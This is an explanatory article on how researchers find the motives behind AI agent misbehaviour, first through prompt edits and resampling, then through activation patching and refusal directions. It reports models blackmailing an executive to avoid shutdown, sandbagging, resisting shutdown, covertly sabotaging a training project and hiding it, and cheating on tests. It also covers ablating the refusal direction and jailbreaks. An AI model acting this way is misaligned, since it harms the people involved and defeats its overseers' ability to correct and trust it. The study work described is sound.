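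The full factorial for ten properties can be run with one rollout of each of the 1,024 prompts instead of 102,400 rollouts in total. Each main effect would still be a comparison of 512 rollouts with 512 others, with a 95% interval of at most about 6 percentage points either side. However, one rollout would give almost no information about any single prompt, and someone would still have to make all 1,024 prompts coherent. Hainmueller and colleagues also faced incoherent combinations in a second experiment, on immigration, and ruled out implausible profiles such as doctors without a college education. An experimenter can rule out implausible prompts in the same way, but must then allow for the properties no longer varying independently in the prompts that remain.

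The funding-email experiment suggests a way to test many candidate causes with fewer prompts. The experimenter removes the strongest ones together until the behaviour nearly disappears, then restores the rest in all combinations. With four properties left to restore, this takes 16 prompts, or 1,600 rollouts. This method can uncover causes that the strongest ones had masked, but it measures their effects only in the stripped-down scenario. The experimenter has to test them in the original scenario to learn whether they matter there too.

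## Finding the motive behind blackmail, sandbagging and other agent misbehaviour

In a 2025 study, Anthropic tested an email agent like the imaginary one in the earlier examples. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down at five o'clock that day. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of rollouts. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model chooses a harmful act without being asked, to protect itself or pursue its goal.

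### Threats of replacement and conflicting goals

Anthropic varied two features of the prompts that might give the model a motive. In prompts with a threat, the emails said that a new model would replace Alex that day, and in prompts without one, they stated that Alex would stay. In prompts with a goal conflict, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests while the company's new leaders were adopting a global outlook. Prompts without a conflict gave the model no goal and described no disagreement. In another scenario, the harmful act is espionage, and a supposed rival company asks Alex for confidential blueprints. The table gives the rates for six of the models, from 100 rollouts per prompt.

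| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the scenario included neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents once. The Wilson interval for 0 cases in 100 rollouts has an upper limit of about 3.7%, so chance cannot explain the larger rates in the table. Anthropic concluded that threats and goal conflicts caused the misbehaviour, but did not claim that they were the only possible causes.

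The models differ in which property matters. A threat alone raised Claude Opus 4's blackmail almost to its full rate, whereas GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when there was also a conflict. GPT-4.1 may have needed both properties, or the conflict alone may have been enough. The espionage column cannot show which, because leaking blueprints is a different act with different opportunities.

Removing the goal conflict also removed the instruction to pursue a goal, and removing the threat also added a promise that the agent was safe, so neither removal changed only one thing. The effect of a goal conflict also depended on the goal, even within one model and one scenario. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals that conflicted with the plans of the company in the scenario, the rate of espionage ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy.

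Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave few harmless options. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the rest of the board was out of reach. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a behaviour is possible, but the table therefore shows the effects of threats and conflicts in settings chosen to make misbehaviour likely. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use.

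The rates also don't show why a threat leads to blackmail. In rollouts with no goal conflict, some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company. Others questioned the claim that the new model had the same priorities, and some directly cited self-preservation. Anthropic suspected a combination of these reasons.

### Later edits to the blackmail scenario

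One line of the prompt told the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, reports that removing an instruction of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this among ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. The line is certainly an important cause, but it probably works together with the threat, since it draws attention to it. It also doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

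Hopman and colleagues also built four more realistic settings, where agents almost never schemed by default. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt text written to encourage independent, goal-directed behaviour could produce high rates of scheming, but text taken from the prompts of real agent products rarely did.

Other additions to the prompt have raised or lowered the blackmail rate. A small addition to Anthropic's prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 0% to 12%. *From 8B to Frontier* examines how system prompts influence larger models, following a study of blackmail in models with 8 billion parameters. Explicit rules against using personal affairs as leverage and against disclosing confidential information lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but its espionage rate only from 96% to 75%.

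*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tests whether models misbehave less when told they are more likely to be caught. It varies the audit probability stated in the system prompt from 0 to 95%, and reports that harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models as the probability rose. Mentioning an audit might also make the scenario look like a test, so the study includes a prompt that explicitly describes it as a behavioural evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about as little with this prompt as with a high audit probability, so it could have been reacting to the audits as signs of a test. Claude Opus 4 barely reacted to the evaluation prompt, which makes that explanation unlikely for this model. Telling the models that blackmail would lead to layoffs or the deactivation of other agents had no consistent effect, although they generally acknowledged these consequences.

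All these edits were made to scenarios in which someone had already found misbehaviour. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), takes a broader approach. The researchers built 11 environments in which they could switch 12 factors on and off independently, then ran over 600,000 evaluations of 23 models with random combinations of these factors. Six factors, such as human monitoring or a threat to the agent's operation, were "strategic", meaning they would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date of the scenario and instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of.

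Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behaviour, though the researchers acknowledge that this share depends on which factors they chose. The effects of individual factors are more informative, particularly because this design separates having a goal from having a goal that conflicts with the company's, which Anthropic had varied together. Each raised the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, which would turn a rate of 10% into 14%, or 50% into 60%. In the blackmail scenario, deleting the line about pursuing goals changed the odds by a factor of 28. Evidently, an edit to a scenario tuned to produce the behaviour can change behaviour far more than a typical factor does across many scenarios.

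### How newer models behave

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in later models. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on a project to remove certain concepts from another model during training. The agent's earlier messages object to removing concepts linked to introspection, but the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it zeroed out the data that specified what to remove, let the training finish and reported success.

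Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once in 20 runs, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs. But most models sometimes intervened without permission and told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking the models because they developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might fail as often in scenarios developed against them.

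### Sandbagging and confusion about the user's wishes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model took a harmful action. An edit is useful here if it would change the behaviour under one suspected motive but not under another. Because nobody knows the true motive, a convincing case needs several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Investigators also need the full transcript and a copy of the files the agent was using, though these may not be enough if the agent interacted with outside services.

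Singh and colleagues applied this approach to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They gave models a simple maths test with documentation saying that a model scoring above 50% on arithmetic would not be deployed and would be trained to forget arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of rollouts, and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. When the documentation instead said a low score would have these consequences, R1 scored below the threshold in only about 1% of rollouts, so it could do the arithmetic.

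R1's chain of thought often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a high or a low score, although the sandbagging looks like self-preservation. Singh and colleagues wrote two edits to clarify the user's wishes without telling the model to do its best. One deleted a sentence about seeing whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation, and added a comment marking the section on consequences as for developers only. The other moved that section into a change log, under a note saying that the developers had removed it from the documentation to hide it from the model, but that the policy still applied. With these clarifications, sandbagging fell to 4.2% in R1 and 0% in o3, and the researchers concluded that confusion explained nearly all of it in both models.

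That conclusion does not follow from these rates alone. Longer documentation makes the threat less prominent, a developers-only comment makes it seem less relevant, and a change log makes it look outdated. Deleting the sentence about deployment removes a reminder of what the model stands to lose. If the model sandbags in order to be deployed, all of these changes might make it sandbag less. A useful baseline edit would make the threat equally inconspicuous while leaving the user's wishes unclear.

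The most direct clarification worked less well. Singh and colleagues added a sentence saying that the goal was an accurate picture of the model's "maximum mathematical capabilities", and R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of rollouts. In many of them, R1 acknowledged the sentence and then reasoned that it had to avoid doing too well in order to be deployed. The researchers interpret this as a failure of the edit, because R1 gave the documentation priority over the user's stated goal. However, a model that wants to be deployed could equally write the same reasoning. It is sensible to check the chain of thought to see whether an edit worked, but an investigator who discounts every edit that fails to remove the behaviour can no longer find evidence against the favoured explanation.

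There is evidence that confusion does not fully explain o3's sandbagging. In the discussion under Singh and colleagues' report, Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote an earlier study of o3's sandbagging, said his team had varied the consequence of a high score. The model sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or knowledge, but not when it led to various other consequences. If o3 was only reading a documented consequence as a hint to underperform, it should have sandbagged in those other cases too.

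Singh's team replied that the user's message mentioned deployment, so only a consequence for deployment would conflict with it and cause confusion. Schoen then shared results from prompts without that message. The other consequences still caused no significant sandbagging, while threats to deployment or knowledge still caused it under many of the prompts. Singh's team agreed that this answered their objection and that they had stated their conclusion about o3 too strongly. They stood by their conclusion about R1, but proposed running the same test on that model.

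Schoen also argued that some combination of edits can probably make almost any misbehaviour disappear. Singh's team developed their edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they at least did not search for a combination that worked on o3. Even so, if an edit removes a behaviour without changing the suspected motive, it shows only that the motive was not enough by itself. Changing the consequence tests the motive more directly, because it changes what the model has to gain.

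### Shutdown resistance and conflicting instructions

Experiments on shutdown resistance raise the same problem. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, reported that models solving a series of maths problems sometimes disabled the mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The investigators concluded from the model's reasoning that it was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance vanished.

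The researchers who first reported the behaviour largely agree that the motive is something like a drive to complete the task. They deny having claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. They are still not satisfied with the current understanding of why training produces such behaviour.

One reader of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested instead that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals but does not find this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction. The clarified prompt would stop the resistance under this interpretation too. Another reader distinguished avoiding shutdown to finish the current task from a general tendency to avoid shutdown whatever the task, and argued that the results provide little evidence for the general tendency.

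An experiment could distinguish the narrow motive from the general tendency by changing the task and keeping the shutdown instruction the same. If the model learns of the shutdown after finishing its work, it should not resist if it has the narrow motive, but should show some resistance if it has the general tendency. Strengthening the instruction to allow shutdown would be less informative, since a sufficiently obedient model would comply whichever motive it had.

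### Changing the author of a note

In another of Singh and colleagues' environments, a model taking a maths test finds a note from an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, the earlier instance replaced the questions with easy ones to prevent the developers from assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. At the end, a form asks whether the model noticed anything suspicious, and answering "no" counts as deception. DeepSeek R1 deceived in 46.9% of rollouts.

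When the note instead came from a whistleblowing developer, R1's rate fell to 7.4%, while other models' rates fell by half at most. R1 almost never hid tampering that an earlier instance had done for fun, so it understood that the note was something to report. Concern about weapons can't explain the difference, because it was the same whoever wrote the note. Singh and colleagues concluded that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with its earlier self, an idea that came from reading its chain of thought.

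They also considered whether R1 trusted its own note more. R1 expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of rollouts when an earlier instance had written it and 16.6% when a developer had. That difference seems too small to explain the fall in deception. This is reasonable evidence against the trust explanation, though R1 may have doubted the developer's note without writing that down.

Changing the note's author also changed how the note addressed its reader. The original ended with an appeal to "another instance of me" and the hope that it would understand. Deleting this hope considerably reduced R1's deception, as did replacing it with advice to make its own decision. The earlier instance had also reported answering "no" on the same form, which gave R1 a precedent for that lie. "Consistency with its earlier self" could therefore mean sharing the earlier instance's values, following its example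 or responding to its appeal.

For three models, Singh and colleagues varied both the author and the reason for the tampering. All three deceived more when the reason was convincing, such as preventing weapons use. But DeepSeek V3.2's preferred author seemed to depend on the reason, and the researchers had little confidence that they could predict its response to a new combination of the two.

### A casual game that looks like a puzzle

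Sometimes an edit introduces a new motive while removing an old one. Singh and colleagues asked models to identify a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in at most 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, a program outputs a "higher" or "lower" hint, which is wrong 30% of the time. The program's code shows which file contains the number. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by reading that file in 76.8% of rollouts.

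Honest success is unlikely because the answers contain so little information. Each higher-or-lower answer provides at most

1 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.12 bits,

so 15 provide less than 2 of the 10 bits needed to identify one number in 1,024. A lucky guess may still hit the number. In one rollout, the model did this calculation itself, noted that success seemed impossible and decided to inspect the code.

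To test whether the pressure of an evaluation encouraged cheating, the researchers described the task as a casual guessing game instead of a serious assessment. Cheating fell to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to mention capture-the-flag competitions more often, where the goal is to find a hidden way into a computer system. The edit had reduced the pressure to succeed, but it had also made the shortcut look more like the intended solution.

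Singh and colleagues infer that the fall in cheating of about 20 points probably underestimates the effect of evaluation pressure. They are right if puzzle-solving thoughts encourage cheating, which seems likely but needs its own test. For example, an experimenter could present the casual version as an ordinary exercise in statistics and see whether the puzzle-solving thoughts disappear and cheating falls further.

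### Recognising a test

Many edits also change whether the scenario looks like a test. Outside a test, an agent would rarely find evidence of an affair, learn that it is about to be replaced and be unable to reach the board all at once. Deleting the replacement threat makes the scenario look less contrived. If recognising a test (evaluation awareness) makes a model behave better, the version with the threat will produce less blackmail than a real threat would, and the experiment will underestimate the threat's effect.

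Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes cases of "reverse" evaluation awareness, in which Gemini models recognised that a scenario was testing for a particular harmful action and deliberately took that action. Singh and colleagues distinguish recognising what a test measures from noticing that a scene is artificial. Only recognising what the test measures gives a model a clear way to tailor its behaviour to it.

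In Anthropic's study, a notice told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and should decide which before acting. Across 500 rollouts, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Believing the scenario may make blackmail much more likely, but this comparison shows only an association, because the model chose what to write. In some rollouts, it may already have been inclined to be cautious, which could have made it more likely both to suspect a test and to refrain from blackmail.

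*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* comes closer to intervening on this belief. It openly tells the model that the scenario is an evaluation, and this barely changed Claude Opus 4's behaviour. The prompts in the two studies differ, and the model may not have believed the statement, but the contrast is still a good reason not to treat the 49-point gap as the effect of recognising a test.

The notice itself had a large effect. The published shares imply that at most 30% of all rollouts with the notice ended in blackmail, compared with at least 86% in both versions with a threat and no notice. Anthropic suggests that models assume the situation is real unless something prompts them to question it. The notice may also have made Claude Opus 4 more careful by telling it to stop and think.

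Counting mentions of testing is only a rough measure of a model's awareness that it is being tested. Kimi K2.5 behaved similarly with and without such mentions in a version of the blackmail scenario, as it did in the funding-email experiment. A commenter on Singh and colleagues' report pointed out that the model might nearly always recognise the test and only sometimes write it down. Another suggested that mentions could even increase as scenarios become more realistic, because a model needs to think about whether it is being tested only when the answer isn't obvious.

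Small samples add to the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the training in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. The difference between those rates is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 45 percentage points, so the data could miss a large effect in either direction.

Excluding rollouts that mention a test can itself bias the comparison. Suppose an agent's more cautious rollouts often mention testing when the prompt contains a threat, but rarely do when it doesn't. Excluding the rollouts that mention testing then removes cautious ones mainly from the threat side, so the threat will appear to increase blackmail even if it has no effect. It is better to report all the rollouts, along with the rate of mentions for each prompt. Researchers can also try to suppress the model's internal recognition that it is being tested, though this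 has side effects too.

### Changing the amount instead of the presence

Varying the amount of a property can rule out more explanations than turning it on and off, because it gives a curve instead of two points. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test of whether Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts out of laziness. The user asked the model to add a type checker, a program that looks for certain kinds of mistakes in code, and to commit one small file. Existing errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13% of rollouts, the model bypassed the checker instead of fixing the errors, sometimes after writing that fixing them would be a lot of work.

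If the model took shortcuts because of the amount of work, fewer errors should lead to fewer shortcuts. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the shortcut rate fell smoothly. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison of many errors with none, because removing every error would also have removed the obstacle to the commit. An accidental change in how the task looked would also be more likely to cause a sudden jump than a steady decline.

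The curve does not rule out every alternative explanation, because more errors also mean longer output from the checker, more code to understand and more chances to fail. To test for laziness more specifically, an experimenter could compare many errors that a single command repairs with the same number that must be fixed separately. The checker's output would be about as long in both cases, but the effort would differ.

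Varying the accuracy of the program's answers in the secret-number task gave a similar curve. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated less as the answers became more accurate. Even when every answer was correct and an ordinary search would always succeed, it still read the file in 8.1% of rollouts. Difficulty explains most of the cheating but not these remaining cases, which could come from a preference for shortcuts or from a harmless habit of reading nearby files.

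### Resampling the chain of thought

Editing the prompt tests what the model responds to, but not which steps in its reasoning lead to the action. Researchers can test those steps by resampling, which means restarting the model many times from an earlier point in its chain of thought. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues developed a version for individual sentences, in which they sample replacements for a sentence, keep those with a different meaning and compare the outcomes that follow.

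In a simpler version, a sentence's score is the change in the behaviour rate when the model has written that sentence. For sentence sᵢ and behaviour B,

score(sᵢ) = P(B | prompt, s₁ … sᵢ) − P(B | prompt, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁).

The second probability averages over everything the model might have written in place of sᵢ. The model generates these alternatives itself, so they are usually more natural than sentences an experimenter inserts.

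Singh and colleagues calculated this score for every sentence in one deceptive and one honest rollout of R1 in the evaluation-tampering experiment, with 50 continuations on each side. Sentences about the previous instance had some of the highest scores, up to 0.207. This is weak evidence by itself, because with so few continuations the uncertainty in a score can be almost ±0.2, and choosing the highest of many scores favours sentences that scored high by chance.

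Removing one sentence can also fail because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. A stronger method resamples every new sentence that contains the idea until it gets one that doesn't. When Singh and colleagues did this for sentences about who had written the note, R1's deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Changing the note's author in the prompt had lowered it to 7.4%. The written reasoning about the author accounts for at most part of the effect, although the filter may have missed some indirect references. The rest may come from computations that R1 did not write out.

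*Thought Branches* (2025), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, applies resampling to the blackmail scenario. It reports that although models often mention self-preservation before blackmailing someone, these sentences have unusually small effects on what follows, so writing "I must protect myself" does little to make blackmail more likely at that point.

This result is compatible with the large effect of the replacement threat in Anthropic's study, because the threat stays in the prompt when the sentence changes. It can still influence the model through other reasoning or without any written reasoning. If the prompt has already made blackmail very likely, the sentence may only reflect an existing tendency. Resampling shows that the written justification has little influence, but it doesn't show whether the threat makes the model try to protect itself.

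The opening of a chain of thought can affect behaviour much more. In the secret-number task, Singh and colleagues wrote two first paragraphs in the style of Kimi K2 Thinking and had the model continue from each. It cheated in 65.3% of rollouts after one and 37.7% after the other. Across ordinary rollouts, cheating was more common when the first ten paragraphs discussed the rules, the grading and what the evaluators expected, instead of going straight to the mathematics. The researchers suspect that such thoughts lead to cheating, but the two paragraphs they wrote may differ in other ways too. Edits to a chain of thought are as likely as edits to a prompt to change several things at once.

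### Whether the model knew that it was doing wrong

Finding what caused an action doesn't show what the model understood when it acted. Suppose deleting one sentence stops an agent from sandbagging. The sentence may have convinced the agent that the user wanted a low score, or given the agent a reason to deceive a user who plainly wanted a high one. The change in the sandbagging rate is the same in both cases. To tell a mistake from misalignment, investigators also need evidence of what the model understood.

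In the type-checker case, they asked Kimi K2 Thinking, as an outside observer, about the same situation. It never said the errors should be left alone, so it probably didn't take the shortcuts because it misunderstood the task. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. A model that knew it had done something wrong might choose a review too narrow to catch the shortcut, but Kimi K2 Thinking chose such reviews no more often after taking shortcuts than after fixing the errors.

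The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were right to be cautious about misalignment, because the model may have recognised the review as a test, misunderstood the choice, or known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide its work. *Model Incrimination* also treats the lack of evidence of a cover-up as only limited evidence that the model is innocent.

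A model's answers can also depend on whose action it is judging. When Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking about its own cheating in the secret-number task, it called reading the file legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never called the same behaviour legitimate when they presented it as someone else's. They suggest the model was rationalising what it had done. The model could evidently recognise the cheating as illegitimate, but we can't tell from either answer whether it did so before opening the file.

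Interventions meant to reveal what a model understands can change what it understands. In another case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to improve a weaker model's general ability at maths, but often wrote the answers to the test questions directly into that model's instructions. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators interpret the original behaviour as poor judgement. However, the model could also infer from the question that someone cared about this form of cheating, which might have deterred it even if it already knew the cheating was wrong.

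Reasoning written before the act is more useful, although it may be incomplete or misleading. In Anthropic's study, Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" before recommending it, so ignorance of the ethical problem is a poor explanation for that rollout. In a scenario from Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading payment notice and later removed a suspicious transfer from the records, without writing that this was fraud. In another run, it recognised that the notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. This shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the problem, but doesn't establish that it did so in the run where it helped.

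Gemini 3.1 Pro left clearer evidence when it sabotaged the training project. Before acting, it wrote that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, and that it needed to intervene subtly. When questioned directly afterwards, it admitted hiding its actions to avoid detection. The plan is good evidence that the model knew the team would object, because it wrote the plan before anyone questioned it. The later admission might partly reflect what the questioner seemed to want. Nobody has established whether the model sabotaged the project because of its stated concern about the experiment, the role it had been given or a suspicion that it was in a test.

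## Removing or replacing parts of the model

R1's deception may have depended partly on computations that did not appear in its output. Researchers with access to a model's internals can study such computations by changing the activations while keeping the text the same.

### What to remove and what to put in its place

At each token position, a language model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a block of neurons called an MLP then transforms what is there. If z is the residual stream, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP, then after layer l

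z_l = z_{l−1} + a_l + m_l.

Every part of the model adds its output to the same list, so a researcher can ablate a head, a neuron or a whole layer by changing what it adds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the options for replacing the original output.

| Method | What replaces the output a |
|---|---|
| zero ablation | 0 |
| mean ablation | the average of a over many inputs |
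| resample ablation | the value of a on another input |

Suppose a neuron has a value of 11 on harmful requests and 9 on harmless ones. Setting it to zero removes that difference, but also removes a constant of about 10 that later layers may depend on. Setting it to the average, 10, removes only the difference. Copying the 9 from a harmless request gives later layers the value they would normally receive for that request. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer copied values, partly because they disturb the model less. But the result depends on which input the value is copied from. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

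Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of activations rather than to one neuron. To remove a direction d of length 1 from an activation h, researchers compute

h′ = h − (h·d)d,

where h·d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. For h = (10, 5) and d = (0.6, 0.8), h·d is 6 + 4 = 10, so

h′ = (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3).

The result, (4, −3), has no component along d, because (4, −3)·(0.6, 0.8) = 0. Removing this one direction changed both numbers. With d = (1, 0), the same formula would set the first number to zero and leave the second unchanged, which is what ablating a single neuron does. The formula is a zero ablation along d. To set the component along d to an average value m instead, a researcher adds m × d to the result.

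### Copying activations between the members of a minimal pair

In activation patching, the replacement comes from the other member of a minimal pair. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one part's activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that part carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer or head shows where the information matters.

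Copying activations can only reveal parts of the model that respond differently to the two prompts. Copying a part that registers that the sentence is in English, for example, has no effect, because it responds the same way to both. If the prompts differ in several properties, the copied activations may carry all of them, in which case the experiment can't separate their effects. Prompts of different lengths cause a further problem, because their positions don't line up. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, copies only as many positions as both runs have, which would put activations on the wrong words after an inserted phrase.

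Activations can be copied in either direction between two runs. Given the earlier pair of questions, about killing a Python process and killing a person, a model might refuse only the second. If copying a part's activations from the refusing run into the answering run produces a refusal, those activations were sufficient to produce it in that run. If copying in the opposite direction stops the refusal, the part's original activations were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first test denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetrical. The table shows what happens when the experimenter copies only part A in an imaginary model where two parts, A and B, control refusal.

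| Condition for refusal | A copied into the answering run | A copied into the refusing run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B signal harm | still answers | stops refusing |
| either A or B signals harm | starts refusing | still refuses |

Each test misses A under one of the two conditions. Similarly, deleting or adding one property of a prompt at a time can miss a cause.

A part can be sufficient without being where the model works out its answer. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Starting from random words, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved value already reflects what the head copied. Restoring the head's output alone does not, but noising identifies both parts. Activations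 copied from later layers reflect more of the model's earlier computation, so sufficiency at a late layer is weak evidence of where the behaviour began.

### The refusal direction

Refusal is one of the most studied examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, which gave a direction

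r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

Removing the component along this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, responding that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

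"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" acknowledges that what the direction represents is unknown, and that it might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The data could not settle this because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal therefore changed together, as the threat and the deadline did in the shutdown message.

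Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also included harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. They then checked whether the activations for each of these instructions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for accepted harmless ones.

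| Instruction | Closer at the end of the instruction to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
|---|---|---|
| harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the model's decision at the end of the prompt. But Zhao and colleagues point out another explanation for the last column. The model may have accepted some harmful instructions because it misjudged them as harmless, so the activations at the end of the prompt could still represent its judgment of harmfulness.

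Zhao and colleagues therefore moved from comparing activations to changing them. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The two are almost at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests, so refusals cannot distinguish the two directions. To tell them apart, they asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words.

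For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No", meaning that the request was safe. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely, if anything. The refusal direction seems to make words typical of refusals more likely, even where they mean that a request is safe.

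A model can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) also treats the harmfulness and refusal directions as separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its response, so the pattern probably depends on the jailbreak.

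### Refusals that have nothing to do with safety

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, exceed their abilities or treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions from 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and safety topics such as crime and hate speech. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

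Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, in most cases until the models refused almost everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Those from prompts that treat the model as human led to replies that it isn't human, while those from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

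Removing directions revealed differences that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets, so other parts of the model must contribute to those refusals. The size of this difference is uncertain because another of their results is hard to reconcile with the collapse in safety refusals. On a pooled test set, removing the direction from their core safety prompts eliminated only 2–14% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing one derived from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 70–87%. Both results still suggest that removing a direction derived from one kind of refusal leaves many other kinds of refusal in place.

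Joad and colleagues take the success of the mixed direction as evidence that the different refusals share a common core. But it may not be the only direction that works. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

### Choosing a control direction

Any disturbance to a model's activations may change its output, so an ablation needs a control, just as a prompt edit needs a paraphrase as its control. The usual control for an ablation is to remove a random direction. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) shows why this may not be enough.

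They studied models that connect a speech component to an existing text model, and asked which of the two refusals depend on. They used a synthetic voice to record 588 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. A request to write malware, for example, had a counterpart about how security staff contain it. They measured the tendency to refuse from the scores z that the model gave to possible first tokens:

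G = log Σ_{t in R} e^{z_t} − log Σ_{t in C} e^{z_t}.

R contains typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", and C contains openings such as "Sure". When G is positive, the model favours refusal. The table shows how removing different directions changed G in the paper's main model, Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Direction removed | Change in G |
|---|---|
| harmful versus harmless, in the text model's layer 16 | −7.10 |
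| harmful versus harmless, where speech enters the text model | −0.01 |
| random | at most 0.02 either way |
| harmless versus harmless | 0.47 on average and at most 1.89, either way |
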